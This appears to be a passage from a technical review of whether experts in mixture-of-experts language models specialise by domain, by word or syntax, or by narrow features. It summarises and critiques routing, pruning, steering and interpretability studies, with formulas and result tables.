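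The report presents these loads as heat maps without a summary number, so the size of the difference is hard to judge. In smaller models, applying the penalty within sequences gave a prediction error of 2.258 at one billion parameters and 2.085 at three billion, compared with 2.253 and 2.080 for the looser method. A penalty applied over whole batches did as well as the looser method at both sizes. The small improvement fits the idea that domain experts are useful, but the report gives no domain loads for these models.

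*MoE Lens* (Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) later applied Muennighoff's measure to DeepSeekMoE and found more limited specialisation. Each expert would receive 9.4% of tokens if routing were even. In each domain, a few experts received far more than that, while most showed little preference. The paper plotted results for English text, French questions and school maths problems, which differ in language and format as well as subject.

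### Domain experts and driver experts

In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the routing scores of favoured experts to test whether those experts affect a model's answers. They distinguish domain experts, which the router prefers for one kind of text, from driver experts, which strongly influence the output.

To find domain experts, they calculate a score for expert $i$ in domain $D$:

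$$S_i(D) = A_i(D)\,\bigl(1 - H_i(D)\bigr)$$

Here $A_i(D)$ is how often the router selects the expert for text in that domain. $H_i(D)$ is the average of $-p \log p$, where $p$ is the expert's weight among the selected experts. A high score should mean that the router selects the expert often and with confidence.

To find driver experts, they disturb an expert's routing score by one unit and compare the model's predictions before ($P$) and after ($Q_i$), summing over possible next tokens $w$:

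$$C_i = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q_i(w)}$$

The domain score uses $-p \log p$, which is close to zero both when $p$ is near one and when $p$ is near zero, so an expert with a negligible weight counts as a confident choice. The score also uses only one domain at a time. An expert that is active on every kind of text could therefore score highly for every domain, although Hu and colleagues define a domain expert by its relative preference.

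They multiplied the chosen experts' routing scores by factors such as 1.2 or 0.8 and tested three models on school maths (GSM8K), MMLU and naming the emotion in lines from a TV series. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Test | Experts changed | Mixtral | DeepSeek-MoE | Qwen1.5-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Domain, raised | +1.96 | +2.14 | +0.45 |
| Maths | Domain, lowered | −1.99 | −3.34 | −0.77 |
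| Maths | Driver, raised | +1.96 | +2.14 | +0.45 |
| Maths | Driver, lowered | −4.91 | −8.81 | −6.14 |
| MMLU | Domain, raised | +0.93 | +1.09 | +1.01 |
| MMLU | Domain, lowered | −0.25 | −2.12 | −1.15 |
| MMLU | Driver, raised | +0.45 | +0.28 | +0.95 |
| MMLU | Driver, lowered | −0.76 | −0.60 | −0.97 |
| Emotion | Domain, raised | +3.23 | +1.63 | +1.16 |
| Emotion | Domain, lowered | −7.26 | −5.52 | −7.18 |
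| Emotion | Driver, raised | +5.48 | +3.62 | +2.98 |
| Emotion | Driver, lowered | −8.30 | −9.34 | −11.04 |

Every increase improved performance and every decrease reduced it, which selection counts alone could not have shown. On maths and emotion, lowering the driver experts reduced performance more than lowering the domain experts in all three models. The experts that the router selects most often for a task are apparently not always the ones that most affect performance on that task.

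The maths results look unreliable, however. Raising the domain experts and raising the driver experts gave identical scores in all three models. Lowering them did not, as it should have if the two sets contained the same experts, so a copying error seems likely. The starting score is also strange. Hu and colleagues give DeepSeek-MoE, a base model with 16 billion parameters, 84.6% on GSM8K. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 81.6% for DeepSeek-V2, which has 236 billion, and 25–31% for test models of about DeepSeek-MoE's size.

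Even if the numbers are right, they don't settle whether ordinary routers sort text by domain. Hu and colleagues didn't change the same number of random experts for comparison, and lowering almost any frequently used expert might hurt performance. They also didn't report how lowering the maths experts affected emotion recognition, so the damage may not be specific to a domain. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so an "MMLU expert" is hardly a domain expert in the usual sense.

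### One amplified expert in ten models

*Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (Do, Le and Tran, 2026) reports the broadest test, covering ten models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters, including OLMoE, several Qwen models and both sizes of gpt-oss.

They first estimate how much each token in a question affects the model's prediction error, and label the top 15–50% "domain-specific" and the rest "common". Each expert $e$ then gets the score

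$$g(e) = P(e \mid D) \times \bigl[P(\text{specific} \mid e) - P(\text{common} \mid e)\bigr]$$

An expert that handles 40% of maths tokens, of which 70% are domain-specific, scores 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.16. Finally, the router's weights for the highest-scoring experts are multiplied by a constant.

In the ten-model test, Do and colleagues tripled the weight of a single expert in each model and tested the models on a tenth of the maths questions in MMLU-Pro. All ten improved, by 3% to 45%. The sample probably held little more than a hundred questions, so the smaller gains could be noise, but it is unlikely that all ten models improved by luck. They conclude that every model had at least one maths expert.

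That conclusion depends on their definition, which does not compare maths with other subjects. An expert that handled the important words in any text would score well for maths, biology and law. The formula can also favour experts that handle few tokens. If 15% of tokens count as domain-specific, an expert that handles half of all maths tokens, of which 30% are domain-specific, scores 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.7) = −0.20. An expert that handles 1% of maths tokens, of which the average 15% are domain-specific, scores 0.01 × (0.15 − 0.85) = −0.007 and ranks higher.

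Do and colleagues also tested four of the models on four subjects, amplifying about 1% of the experts. Average accuracy rose by 1.5 to 3.7 points in three models and by 14.5 points in gpt-oss-120b. The table shows gpt-oss-120b's accuracy (in per cent) with their method and two alternatives. RICE is an earlier method that amplifies experts associated with "thinking" rather than with a subject.

| Subject | Original | Domain experts amplified | RICE | Fine-tuned |
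|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 74.0 | 87.5 | 82.8 | 77.4 |
| Biology | 72.8 | 88.1 | 85.8 | 86.8 |
| Physics | 82.4 | 82.6 | 81.8 | 80.9 |
| Chemistry | 50.2 | 79.2 | 78.0 | 79.8 |

In chemistry, all three methods raised accuracy from 50% to nearly 80%. If amplifying "thinking" experts works about as well as amplifying chemistry experts, the gain probably has little to do with chemistry. The original model may have been failing for some other reason, such as getting lost in long calculations. In one published example, the smaller gpt-oss model made more than 20 numerical guesses on a competition problem, then stopped and answered 0, while the steered version correctly answered 25.

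Varying the settings for gpt-oss-20b on biology also gave results that fit poorly with specialisation by domain. The unmodified model scored 76.4%. Amplifying the top 20 experts raised this to 78.7%, but amplifying only the top five or ten lowered it to 73.6% and 73.3%, even though these should be the most specialised. Cutting the weight of the top 20 to a tenth gave 77.0%, the same as multiplying it by ten. If these experts were essential to biology, suppressing them should have lowered the score.

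The transfer tests give the view more support. Amplifying experts chosen on MMLU-Pro also improved results on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, by 4.8 to 27.1 points on average, and on competition maths by 12.3 to 27.3 points. Some of these tests are very small (5.3 points in GPQA biology is one question out of 19), but the gains are not confined to the questions used to choose the experts. No test across subjects amplified the maths experts while the model answered biology questions.

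### Removing a domain's own experts

The best evidence for this view is a test across subjects by Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*. They used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, with 256 routed experts per layer. In each layer, they ranked the experts by their total router weight on maths, code and science questions. They then removed the experts that were in the top 128 for one domain but not for the others. The table gives the scores in per cent.

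| Experts removed | Maths (AIME 2024) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 |
| Maths | 67.3 | 65.3 | 69.2 |
| Code | 78.7 | 55.7 | 71.7 |
| Science | 79.3 | 61.1 | 59.1 |

Removing a domain's experts lowered the score on that domain by 7 to 12 points and changed scores on the others by less than 2.5. General damage to the model can't explain that pattern, so these experts contributed to performance on their domain and weren't just used often. The losses were moderate, though, and the model could still do much of each task without those experts.

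The result conflicts less than it seems to with the removal test by Salomone and colleagues, in which only Command A+'s Arabic experts passed the strict criteria. In that test, removing the code experts still raised the prediction error on code by 0.49, against a threshold of 0.08 from random experts, and the maths experts also exceeded their threshold (0.37 against 0.15). Dong's team excluded experts that ranked highly in several domains, which makes a clean result more likely.

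The two teams also seem to have grouped experts differently. Salomone and colleagues appear to have disabled the same 16 expert numbers in every layer, while Dong's team chose experts separately in each layer. Expert numbers don't correspond across layers, so disabling the same ones throughout could have hidden real specialists.

DeepSeek-R1's routing isn't completely flat, because it inherits DeepSeek-V3's limit of four out of eight machines per token. But that limit doesn't depend on which document a token comes from, so it is very different from EMO's pool.

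Dong and colleagues also kept only a quarter of R1's experts, the fraction at which EMO's standard model lost most of its ability. With their selection method, Easy-EP, R1 still scored 72.8% on AIME 2024, down from 77.1%, but its score on medical licensing questions fell from 92.7% to 26.6%. Ordinary training can therefore produce a small set of experts that is enough for competition maths, at least in a very large model, but it did not do so for medicine.

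### Frequent selection and importance

The same study shows that counting how often experts are selected is a poor way to identify the ones a domain needs. Dong and colleagues used four methods to choose which half of R1's experts to keep, and averaged each method's scores on eight tests.

| Experts kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 256 | 67.2 |
| 128 chosen by Easy-EP | 66.6 |
| 128 with the highest total router weight | 56.5 |
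| 128 selected most often | 31.6 |
| 128 at random | 17.4 |

Selection frequency did better than chance but lost more than half of the model's score. Easy-EP multiplies each expert's router weight by the length of its output vector, and gives more importance to tokens whose hidden states the experts change most. The difference between the two methods suggests that the router often selects experts that contribute little, and that some rarely selected experts are essential.

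Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, found an even weaker connection between how often an expert is selected and how much it matters for a single token. In OLMoE and two other models, they took the experts active on a token and compared removing the one with the highest selection rate to removing the one with the lowest. Removing the more frequently selected expert did not reliably do more harm at any layer they tested. Three other statistics, including average router weight, also failed to reliably predict which removal would do more harm. With 200 tokens per test, they could have missed small effects.

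Engmann and colleagues also found that removing seven of a token's eight active experts from one OLMoE layer raised the average prediction error by less than 0.083 in the layers they tested among the first ten, but by 0.431 in the last layer. The expert that received nearly all tokens from scientific papers is in the first layer, where losing most of the active experts made little difference. The tests used Wikipedia text, so that expert could still matter for scientific papers, but its near-100% selection rate isn't evidence that it does.

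## The view that routers follow words, syntax and the shape of hidden states

A router can send scientific papers and web pages to different experts without responding to their subject matter. Papers contain more formulas, citations and section numbers, so an expert that handles those will receive more tokens from papers in any field. Sceptics think much apparent domain specialisation comes from differences like these. Older sceptical studies attribute it to words and syntax, and newer ones to the arrangement of the hidden states.

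### Mixtral's test on the Pile

Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, tested whether Mixtral's experts specialise in fields such as mathematics, biology and philosophy. They counted how often the router chose each of the eight experts in the first, middle and last layers for text from several subsets of the Pile. The counts were very similar for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only DM Mathematics, a set of computer-generated problems, differed slightly, and the team put this down to its artificial and narrow language.

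The team did find patterns on a smaller scale. Indentation in code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers. The words "self" in Python and "Question" in English each often went through a single expert, even though each took up several tokens. The team concluded that the router shows "some structured syntactic behavior".

The flat counts are nearly as hard to explain if routers sort by word as if they sort by subject. Papers written in LaTeX and essays on philosophy use different words, so a router that sorted by word should have separated them too. But with only eight experts, each handles thousands of different words, and the differences may average out.

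The same analysis also suggests that routing depends on more than the current word. If routing were random, a token would have the same top expert as the previous token 12.5% of the time. The rate was 14–15% in the first layer but 24–28% in the middle layer. The words are the same in both layers, so the increase probably comes from something that neighbouring tokens share, such as a phrase, a grammatical structure or a topic. Jiang and colleagues did not separate these possibilities.

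Mixtral may also be an unusual case, because its experts probably began as copies of one dense network. OLMoE's experts did not, and Muennighoff's team found that they had strong domain preferences. But Lasy and colleagues report results consistent with Mixtral's in two newer models, OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, where routing across the Pile's subsets stays close to each subset's share of the corpus.

### OpenMoE's experts for "have" and "would"

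Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made the stronger claim in *OpenMoE* that routing depends mainly on the token's identity and hardly at all on its context. They trained models from scratch, and the main version has 32 experts per layer, two of which process each token. The router sent slightly more code to one expert and slightly more text from books to another, but most experts showed no clear specialisation in any kind of text. Routing was also similar across four programming languages, but it differed more between human languages. For example, simplified and traditional Chinese both went more often to experts 5 and 16, while Japanese and Korean went more often to expert 14.

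The team then listed the tokens that each expert received most often. Expert 30 received "have", "has" and "had", and expert 31 received "can", "will" and "would". Expert 21, which received much of the code and maths, received the equals sign, "and" and line breaks especially often. On this account, it receives code and maths only because they contain so many of these tokens, not because it specialises in either domain. Word fragments such as "ed" and "an" went to the same few experts in very different sentences.

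These preferences formed early and barely changed between saved versions of the model 200 billion tokens apart, even though Xue and colleagues cut the share of code in the training text from 52% to 20% and changed the training objective. The team even proposed removing the trainable router after the first phase of training.

Their examples are an easy test, because "ed" and "an" have much the same function in every subject. The main model was also weak, scoring 26.2% on MMLU, barely above chance. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick blame insufficient training for its insensitivity to context. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Xue's team saw the same pattern in DeepSeekMoE, a considerably stronger model, though not in Mixtral.

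### The same word in different contexts

The claim that context hardly matters is easy to test, because researchers can keep the word fixed and change the text around it.

In *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context*, Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas (2024) tested whether routing depends on context in Google's Switch models, which have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. They checked whether pairs of words that people rated as similar in meaning also had similar router probabilities. If the router uses context, this correlation should rise when the words appear in sentences.

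| Part of the model | Experts per layer | Words alone | Words in sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | average of five sizes | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Decoder | 8 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Decoder | 16 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Decoder | 32 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Decoder | 64 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Decoder | 128 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

The decoder results are more relevant to current language models, most of which have only a decoder. In the decoder, context made a clear difference with 64 or 128 experts but almost none with eight or 16. This could help explain why early studies of models with few experts found so little effect of context. But the correlation fell at 32 experts, so the trend is not smooth.

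Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested gpt-oss-20b on the word "apple" in an everyday passage and a coding passage. The experts selected for the word overlapped less in later layers than in the first layer. The result was similar for a six-token sentence in an everyday context and a medical one.

The test contradicts the claim that routing ignores context, but it is weak evidence for domain experts. It covers one word and one sentence, and it lacks a control comparing "apple" in two different everyday passages. If the overlap shrank just as much between those passages, the change of subject would not explain the drop.

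*Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale* (2025) comes closer to that control, with a larger experiment. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues used about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, which has the same meaning in some pairs and different meanings in others. They counted how many experts the two uses of the word had in common and corrected for chance overlap. In DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models, the overlap was smaller when the meanings differed, and the gap was widest in the middle layers.

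This result qualifies both early findings. Mixtral's router does respond to meaning, although its expert counts hardly vary by topic, and context affects routing even when the word stays the same. However, the models were prompted to define the word in its context, which probably made its meaning more prominent than in ordinary text. Sensitivity to meaning also doesn't imply specialisation by domain, since a router could separate two senses of "run" and still send medical and legal text to the same experts.

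*Routes of Reasoning* (2026) extends the point from the meaning of words to what the model is doing. It finds that the router's scores in Qwen3-30B-A3B show the kind of reasoning under way at individual tokens, and that surface wording does not explain this result. The scores cover every expert, including those the router does not select, so they contain more information than the selections themselves.

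### How much words and syntax still explain

Routing remains closely tied to words even though context affects it. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a network to reconstruct text from only the list of selected experts, and it recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. This result does not show that words alone determine routing, because the selections could reveal both the word and its context, and the network also used the selections for neighbouring tokens to work out each word.

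Descriptions of single experts also tend to involve grammar and form. Herbst and colleagues published labels for experts in OLMoE's middle layers, including one for colons and line breaks in lists, one for prepositions and verbs that express relations, and one for fragments of rare surnames. Some labels involve a subject, but often narrowly. One expert handles legal case citations and abbreviated journal titles, and another handles pieces of chemical names. An expert that handles case citations would receive more tokens from legal text than from recipes, but might contribute nothing to a legal argument that cites no cases.

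*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a similar mixture in a model with 8,192 experts in total. One cluster of 36 experts promotes the digits 1 to 9, and another of 13 promotes auxiliary verbs such as "was" and "had". But the model also has a geographic expert that affects content. Replacing its output roughly halved the probability of geographic words where they were relevant and had no effect on control prompts.

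Simple word lists, however, predict routing poorly. Lasy and colleagues listed the 100 tokens that appeared most often with each expert and used each list to predict when its expert would be active. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of "active" predictions that are right with the share of active cases caught, and is 1 for perfect predictions. The lists scored 0.30 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.34 on OLMoE, while always predicting "active" would score 0.26. An expert is clearly more than a short list of words, although the test is somewhat unfair to the word-based view because lists of the most frequent tokens fill up with words that are common everywhere.

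### A committee that serves every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that routers give most of their weight to the same few experts, which they call a "standing committee", whatever the subject. To find this committee, they sort MMLU's 57 subjects into nine domains, then take the following steps in each layer.

1. They record the router's probabilities at the last token of each question and average them within each domain.
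2. They check that questions in a domain have routing that is similar to one another's and different from that of the nearest other domain. Only domains that are distinct enough go on to the next step.
3. They rank the experts in each domain by average weight. Candidates for the committee must be among the top $k$ in more than 80% of domains, which means at least eight of the nine.
4. The committee consists of the candidates with the best combinations of high average rank and small variation in rank.

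The second step requires routing to differ between domains, which is odd for a study that calls specialisation an illusion. However, the differences can be real but small compared with what the domains share.

The team tested OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. On average, any two domains had nearly the same top experts. The overlap between two domains' lists of top experts, calculated as the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either, averaged 0.87 in all three models. For comparison, two lists of eight with seven experts in common would score 0.78. The next table summarises the paper's layer-by-layer results.

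| Model | Committee size | Lowest and highest share of routing weight | Average share | Layers where the share exceeds half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 1–3 of 64 experts | 14.5–44.0% | 26% | 0 of 16 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 1–4 of 64 | 20.4–70.5% | 43% | 10 of 26 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1–5 of 128 | 14.2–67.0% | 36% | 5 of 48 |

The committee receives more than half of the routing weight in only 15 of the 90 layers, although according to the abstract it "consistently captures the majority of routing mass". The concentration is still striking, because with even routing a single expert would get 1.6% of the weight in the first two models and 0.8% in the third. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has the strongest committees even though it also has two shared experts, which are meant to handle common work.

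The choice of the last token is a bigger problem than the exaggerated abstract. MMLU prompts usually end with "Answer:", after which the model has to name a letter. If the audit's prompts ended this way, it mostly compared one token with itself, where the model's task is the same in every subject. The result would then be weak evidence of how the router handles "enzyme" or "plaintiff" earlier in the question. It is also hard to see how four of 64 experts could take 70% of the weight on all text in a model whose training spreads the load across experts.

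Wang, Xu and colleagues do provide some evidence from other tokens. Words such as "which", "suppose", "the" and "in" repeatedly activated committee members in at least three domains, while chemical symbols and financial jargon were spread over many experts. They conclude that the committee handles reasoning structure and syntax while peripheral experts handle domain knowledge, so even on their account some experts may specialise by domain.

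A second test used web text in ten languages, which the team sorted into four groups. DeepSeek-V2-Lite again had small committees, with 12–66% of the weight, but their members had mostly changed. Of the 14 layers with results for both tests, six had no committee member in common and the other eight had only one. Committee membership therefore seems to depend on the kind of text, even though it is stable across exam subjects.

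The team also disabled the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The share of correct MMLU answers fell from 39% to 12%, 9% and 3% in the three layers they highlight, and the share of questions without an answer rose from 3% to more than a third. They acknowledge that they did not compare this with disabling other experts that the router uses equally often. Loss of knowledge alone would not explain the lowest score, because the model still answered 62% of the questions, and random guessing on those would have got about 15% of the total right. Disabling the committee may have damaged how the model gives answers more than what it knows.

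Zhou and colleagues checked whether the neurons important for each domain are all in the same heavily used experts. In every domain and layer they examined, that domain's neurons were overrepresented in some experts. A model can therefore have both heavily used general experts and experts that favour a domain.

### Why similar hidden states get similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer an explanation that applies whether routing follows words, grammar or subjects. A router is a matrix, so the difference between two tokens' scores is that matrix multiplied by the difference between their hidden states. Tokens with similar hidden states must therefore get similar scores.

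Their Proposition 1 makes this precise. Let $R$ be the router's matrix and $h_i$ and $h_j$ the hidden states of two tokens. Then

$$\|R h_i - R h_j\| \;\le\; \|R\,\Pi\|\;\|\Pi(h_i - h_j)\| \;+\; \|R\,(I-\Pi)(h_i - h_j)\|$$

- The left side is the distance between the two tokens' lists of expert scores.
- $\Pi$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the main directions of the hidden states, meaning the few hundred or more directions that account for most of their size in a sample of text.
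- $\|R\,\Pi\|$ is the largest factor by which the router can magnify a difference along those directions.
- $\|\Pi(h_i - h_j)\|$ is the distance between the two hidden states along those directions.
- The last term is the effect of all the remaining directions ($I$ leaves a vector unchanged, so $I-\Pi$ keeps what $\Pi$ removes). It is small if the hidden states vary little along them.

The proof writes the difference between the hidden states as the sum of these two parts, applies the router to each, and uses the fact that the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. This works for any router matrix, even a random one, which fits the finding by Fan and colleagues that models with frozen random routers did about as well as models with trained ones.

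To check the idea, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran 16 passages of web text through five models and compared all pairs of tokens in the middle layer. Tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores in every model. Tokens with very different hidden states sometimes had different scores and sometimes similar ones, so plots of the pairs form a triangle. These plots are better evidence than the inequality, because in DeepSeek-V2-Lite the differences in scores were far below the limit it sets.

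Different hidden states can share experts because the router discards most of the information in them. It may reduce 2,048 numbers to 64 scores, so many differences between hidden states have no effect on the scores. Load balancing can increase this loss by training the router to ignore directions that all tokens share. The model also uses only the highest scores. With the four-expert router from the toy example in the first section, the hidden state (1, 2) gives scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, while (3, 8) gives 6, 4, −1 and −3. Both go to experts 1 and 2, although the two vectors are far apart.

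The abstract therefore goes too far in calling similar hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use. The triangles show that they are not necessary. They are also not quite sufficient, because the proposition limits differences in scores, and a tiny difference can change which expert is selected. In the toy example, (1, 1.02) gives expert 2 a score of 0.51 and expert 3 a score of 0.49, so expert 2 runs alongside expert 1. With (1, 0.98), the scores swap and expert 3 runs instead.

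This also happens in real models. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick removed all but the 1,200 strongest of 2,048 directions, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. Small directions that hardly affect the distance between hidden states can affect which lower-ranked experts run.

### Whether this refutes domain experts or explains them

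The geometric account mostly explains domain specialisation. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also compared whole passages, 100 from general web text and 100 from a collection of mathematical text. Passages with similar average hidden states used similar experts. Passages from different collections had less similar hidden states than passages from the same collection, and the researchers say this is why earlier studies found specialised experts.

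The proposition doesn't rule out domain experts. It also applies to EMO's scores, which come from a linear router too, and Wang, Bhagia and Min found that EMO's expert groups follow subjects. The groups in their standard model mostly follow surface patterns. The proposition can't explain this difference, because it holds for both models.

EMO also casts doubt on the claim that specialisation is a property of the hidden states and "not of the routing architecture". The two models share an architecture and differ only in their training objective. Each expert adds its output to the hidden state, which routers in later layers take as input, and training adjusts the experts and routers together. Changing the routing rule can therefore change the arrangement of the hidden states that is supposed to explain the routing.

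The sceptics' best point is that domain patterns in routing do not by themselves prove that experts specialise by domain. A router responds to any difference between hidden states that its rows pick up, whether that comes from vocabulary, formatting, grammar or topic. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that standing committees arise the same way, because shared syntax produces shared directions in the hidden states. To prove that an expert specialises in law, researchers would have to show that legal text still reaches it when the words and format are matched with those of other text.

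Even then, the expert might not be devoted to law. Its row in the router can partly align with several unrelated directions, so the expert could receive both legal citations and chess notation even though their hidden states have little in common.

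## The view that experts hold many narrow features

Three studies from 2026 describe experts through features narrower than a subject or a type of word, such as LaTeX brackets or Java import statements. Neither of the broader categories fits an expert that receives both legal citations and chess notation. The studies disagree about how the features within one expert relate to each other. Lasy and colleagues think they are mostly unrelated, while Herbst and colleagues think they usually make up one narrow task. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, find that they tend to form a subfield of a familiar subject.

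### Why unrelated features might share an expert

The narrow topics, constructions and formats found in text far outnumber the experts in any layer. Lasy and colleagues call these micro-domains, and give anatomy, diseases and medical procedures as examples within medicine. Each expert therefore has to handle many micro-domains, and the dispute is about which ones share an expert. Under the domain specialisation hypothesis, an expert handles similar micro-domains, so a single subject describes it. Under the superposed specialisation hypothesis, which the team favours, an expert handles micro-domains that have little in common. The two hypotheses differ only if there are more micro-domains than experts, since otherwise each micro-domain could have its own expert.

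The team's main argument for superposed specialisation is that features sharing neurons interfere when they occur together. Anatomy and diseases often come up together, so they would interfere if an expert stored them in the same neurons. Anatomy and chess rarely do, so one expert can use the same neurons for both and apply a different transformation to each. This is plausible, but it leaves out an advantage of grouping related topics, since knowledge about anatomy may also be useful for diseases.

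The other argument is that load balancing spreads each subject over many experts if a batch of text covers only a few subjects. OLMoE's batches hold four million tokens, enough to cover a wide range of subjects, so the argument is weak for that model unless training balanced the load over smaller portions of each batch.

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) trained very small models to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then rebuild them. They compared a dense model with models that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The more experts a model had, the fewer features it packed into each dimension. The dense model rebuilt its input more accurately, although the difference shrank as the number of experts grew.

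Features in different experts cannot interfere with each other in such a model. Lasy and colleagues infer that training pushes the router to put features that rarely occur together into the same expert. They add that an expert could store each of its features cleanly even if the router sends it an odd mixture. The small models can't test the inference about grouping because their features occurred independently, so none were more closely related than others.

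### Which features predict an expert's selection

To test the two hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the features that most favour each expert. They start with the margin by which an expert is selected or misses out:

$$m_i(x) = s_i - \tau_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the expert's score and $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest score among the other experts, so the expert runs if the margin is positive. They then estimate how much each active feature $f$ adds to the margin:

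$$c_{if}(x) = z_f\, d_f \cdot \nabla_x m_i(x)$$

Here $z_f$ is how active the feature is, $d_f$ is its direction in the hidden state, and the gradient $\nabla_x m_i(x)$ is how the margin changes with a small change in the hidden state. To score a feature for an expert, the team took the feature's average positive contribution on tokens the expert processed and subtracted the average on tokens it did not. They assigned each feature to at most one expert and kept the 20 highest-scoring features per expert.

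A language model then described each feature in words, and the team sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had one coherent domain, its 20 features should all fall into one cluster. They fell into 11.3 clusters on average in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. Twenty features drawn at random from 50 clusters of equal size would fall into

$$50 \times \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

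clusters. The features of one expert are therefore more closely related than a random set, but far from a single subject.

The result is far from the prediction of one cluster, which is reasonable if the experts divide the clusters neatly among themselves, since 50 clusters over 32 experts is fewer than two each. The comparison with chance is less reliable, because real clusters are unlikely to be equal in size. For example, if five of the 50 clusters held 60% of the features, a random set of features would span only about 12 clusters, close to the observed figures. Shuffling the selected features among the experts and recounting the clusters would give a better baseline.

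One randomly chosen expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b has a mixture of features, including words for bruises and other injuries, code and scientific notation, the last parts of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes and resistors. Lasy and colleagues also mention an expert that responds to both C/C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

The features predict routing well. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, a simple classifier using them predicted which experts would run with an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.30 for a table based on the current word. In OLMoE the difference was smaller (0.74 against 0.56). Prediction also improved when the classifier could use more features per token. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, its F1 score rose from 0.28 with only the most active feature to 0.79 with 128.

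The team interprets this improvement as a sign that routing depends on several distinct concepts. But it is weak evidence that those concepts are unrelated, because a token in a legal judgment could activate dozens of features that all relate to law.

### The Pile check and the explanation scores

Lasy and colleagues also repeated Mixtral's test on the Pile, using gpt-oss-20b and about ten million tokens from 16 subsets. They used the ratio described earlier, which is 1 if an expert has no preference for or against a subset. The model runs four of its 32 experts per token, so with an even load a fully dedicated expert could reach 8. Most ratios were close to 1 in an early, a middle and a late layer, although a few experts strongly favoured GitHub or arXiv.

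This rules out a layer in which each subset is routed almost entirely to its own experts, but not one with milder preferences. The subsets are also imperfect stand-ins for subjects, as the team acknowledges, because real domains could cut across them.

The team then had a language model write a description of each expert from its 45 most important features. Another model received the description and 100 passages, 15 of which contained tokens that the router had sent to that expert, and had to identify those passages. The descriptions scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for the lists of frequent tokens described earlier. The improvement on gpt-oss-20b is about 65%. Lasy and colleagues reported 57% in the version they presented at ICML in 2026.

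Access to whole passages does not explain the gain. On gpt-oss-20b, descriptions written from passages that activated the expert, without separating the features, scored 0.42, the same as descriptions based on pairs of neighbouring words. The passage-based descriptions were usually too broad and matched many passages the expert had not processed, while the word-pair descriptions were usually too narrow. Grouping the evidence by feature helped with both problems, as expected if an expert has several separate roles.

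A score of 0.49 still leaves much unexplained. In one version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, 47% of the passages the model picked were correct, and it found 64% of those it should have. The scoring model seems adequate, since it agreed with human raters on 86% of 150 examples, while the raters agreed with each other on 81%.

Lasy and colleagues argue that an expert which often processes Spanish will also have many other roles, and that Spanish will be a small part of its work on a broad range of text. They don't deny that experts can favour a domain. Their view is consistent with the removal test by Dong and colleagues, because an expert can be very important for one domain even if most of what it processes comes from others.

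### One narrow task per expert

Herbst and colleagues also reject broad domain experts, but they think a typical expert has a single role that can be described in a short sentence. They start with neurons, using a method called k-sparse probing to test six MoE models and six dense ones on 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX, 20 elements of code, and 10 text properties such as capital letters and digits.

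1. Collect tokens with and without the concept, such as tokens inside and outside a fraction.
2. Pick the $k$ neurons whose average activity differs most between the two groups.
3. Train a simple classifier to recognise the concept from those neurons alone.
4. Test it on tokens left out of training, and keep the best result from any layer (and from any expert, in MoE models).

If one neuron is enough to identify a concept, that neuron largely represents that concept alone. In MoE models, a single neuron often gave nearly the best possible score, while dense models usually needed several. OLMoE did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Models that ran a smaller share of their experts also tended to have neurons more specific to one concept. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 6% of its experts, scored higher than Mixtral, which runs 25%.

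The comparison probably favours the MoE models. The team could pick the best result from 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but from only a few dozen layers in a dense model. For MoE models, the team also used only the tokens routed to the expert under test, which can make the task easier. If 90% of those tokens have the concept and the team did not rebalance the sample, a classifier that always predicts "yes" gets an F1 score of 0.95.

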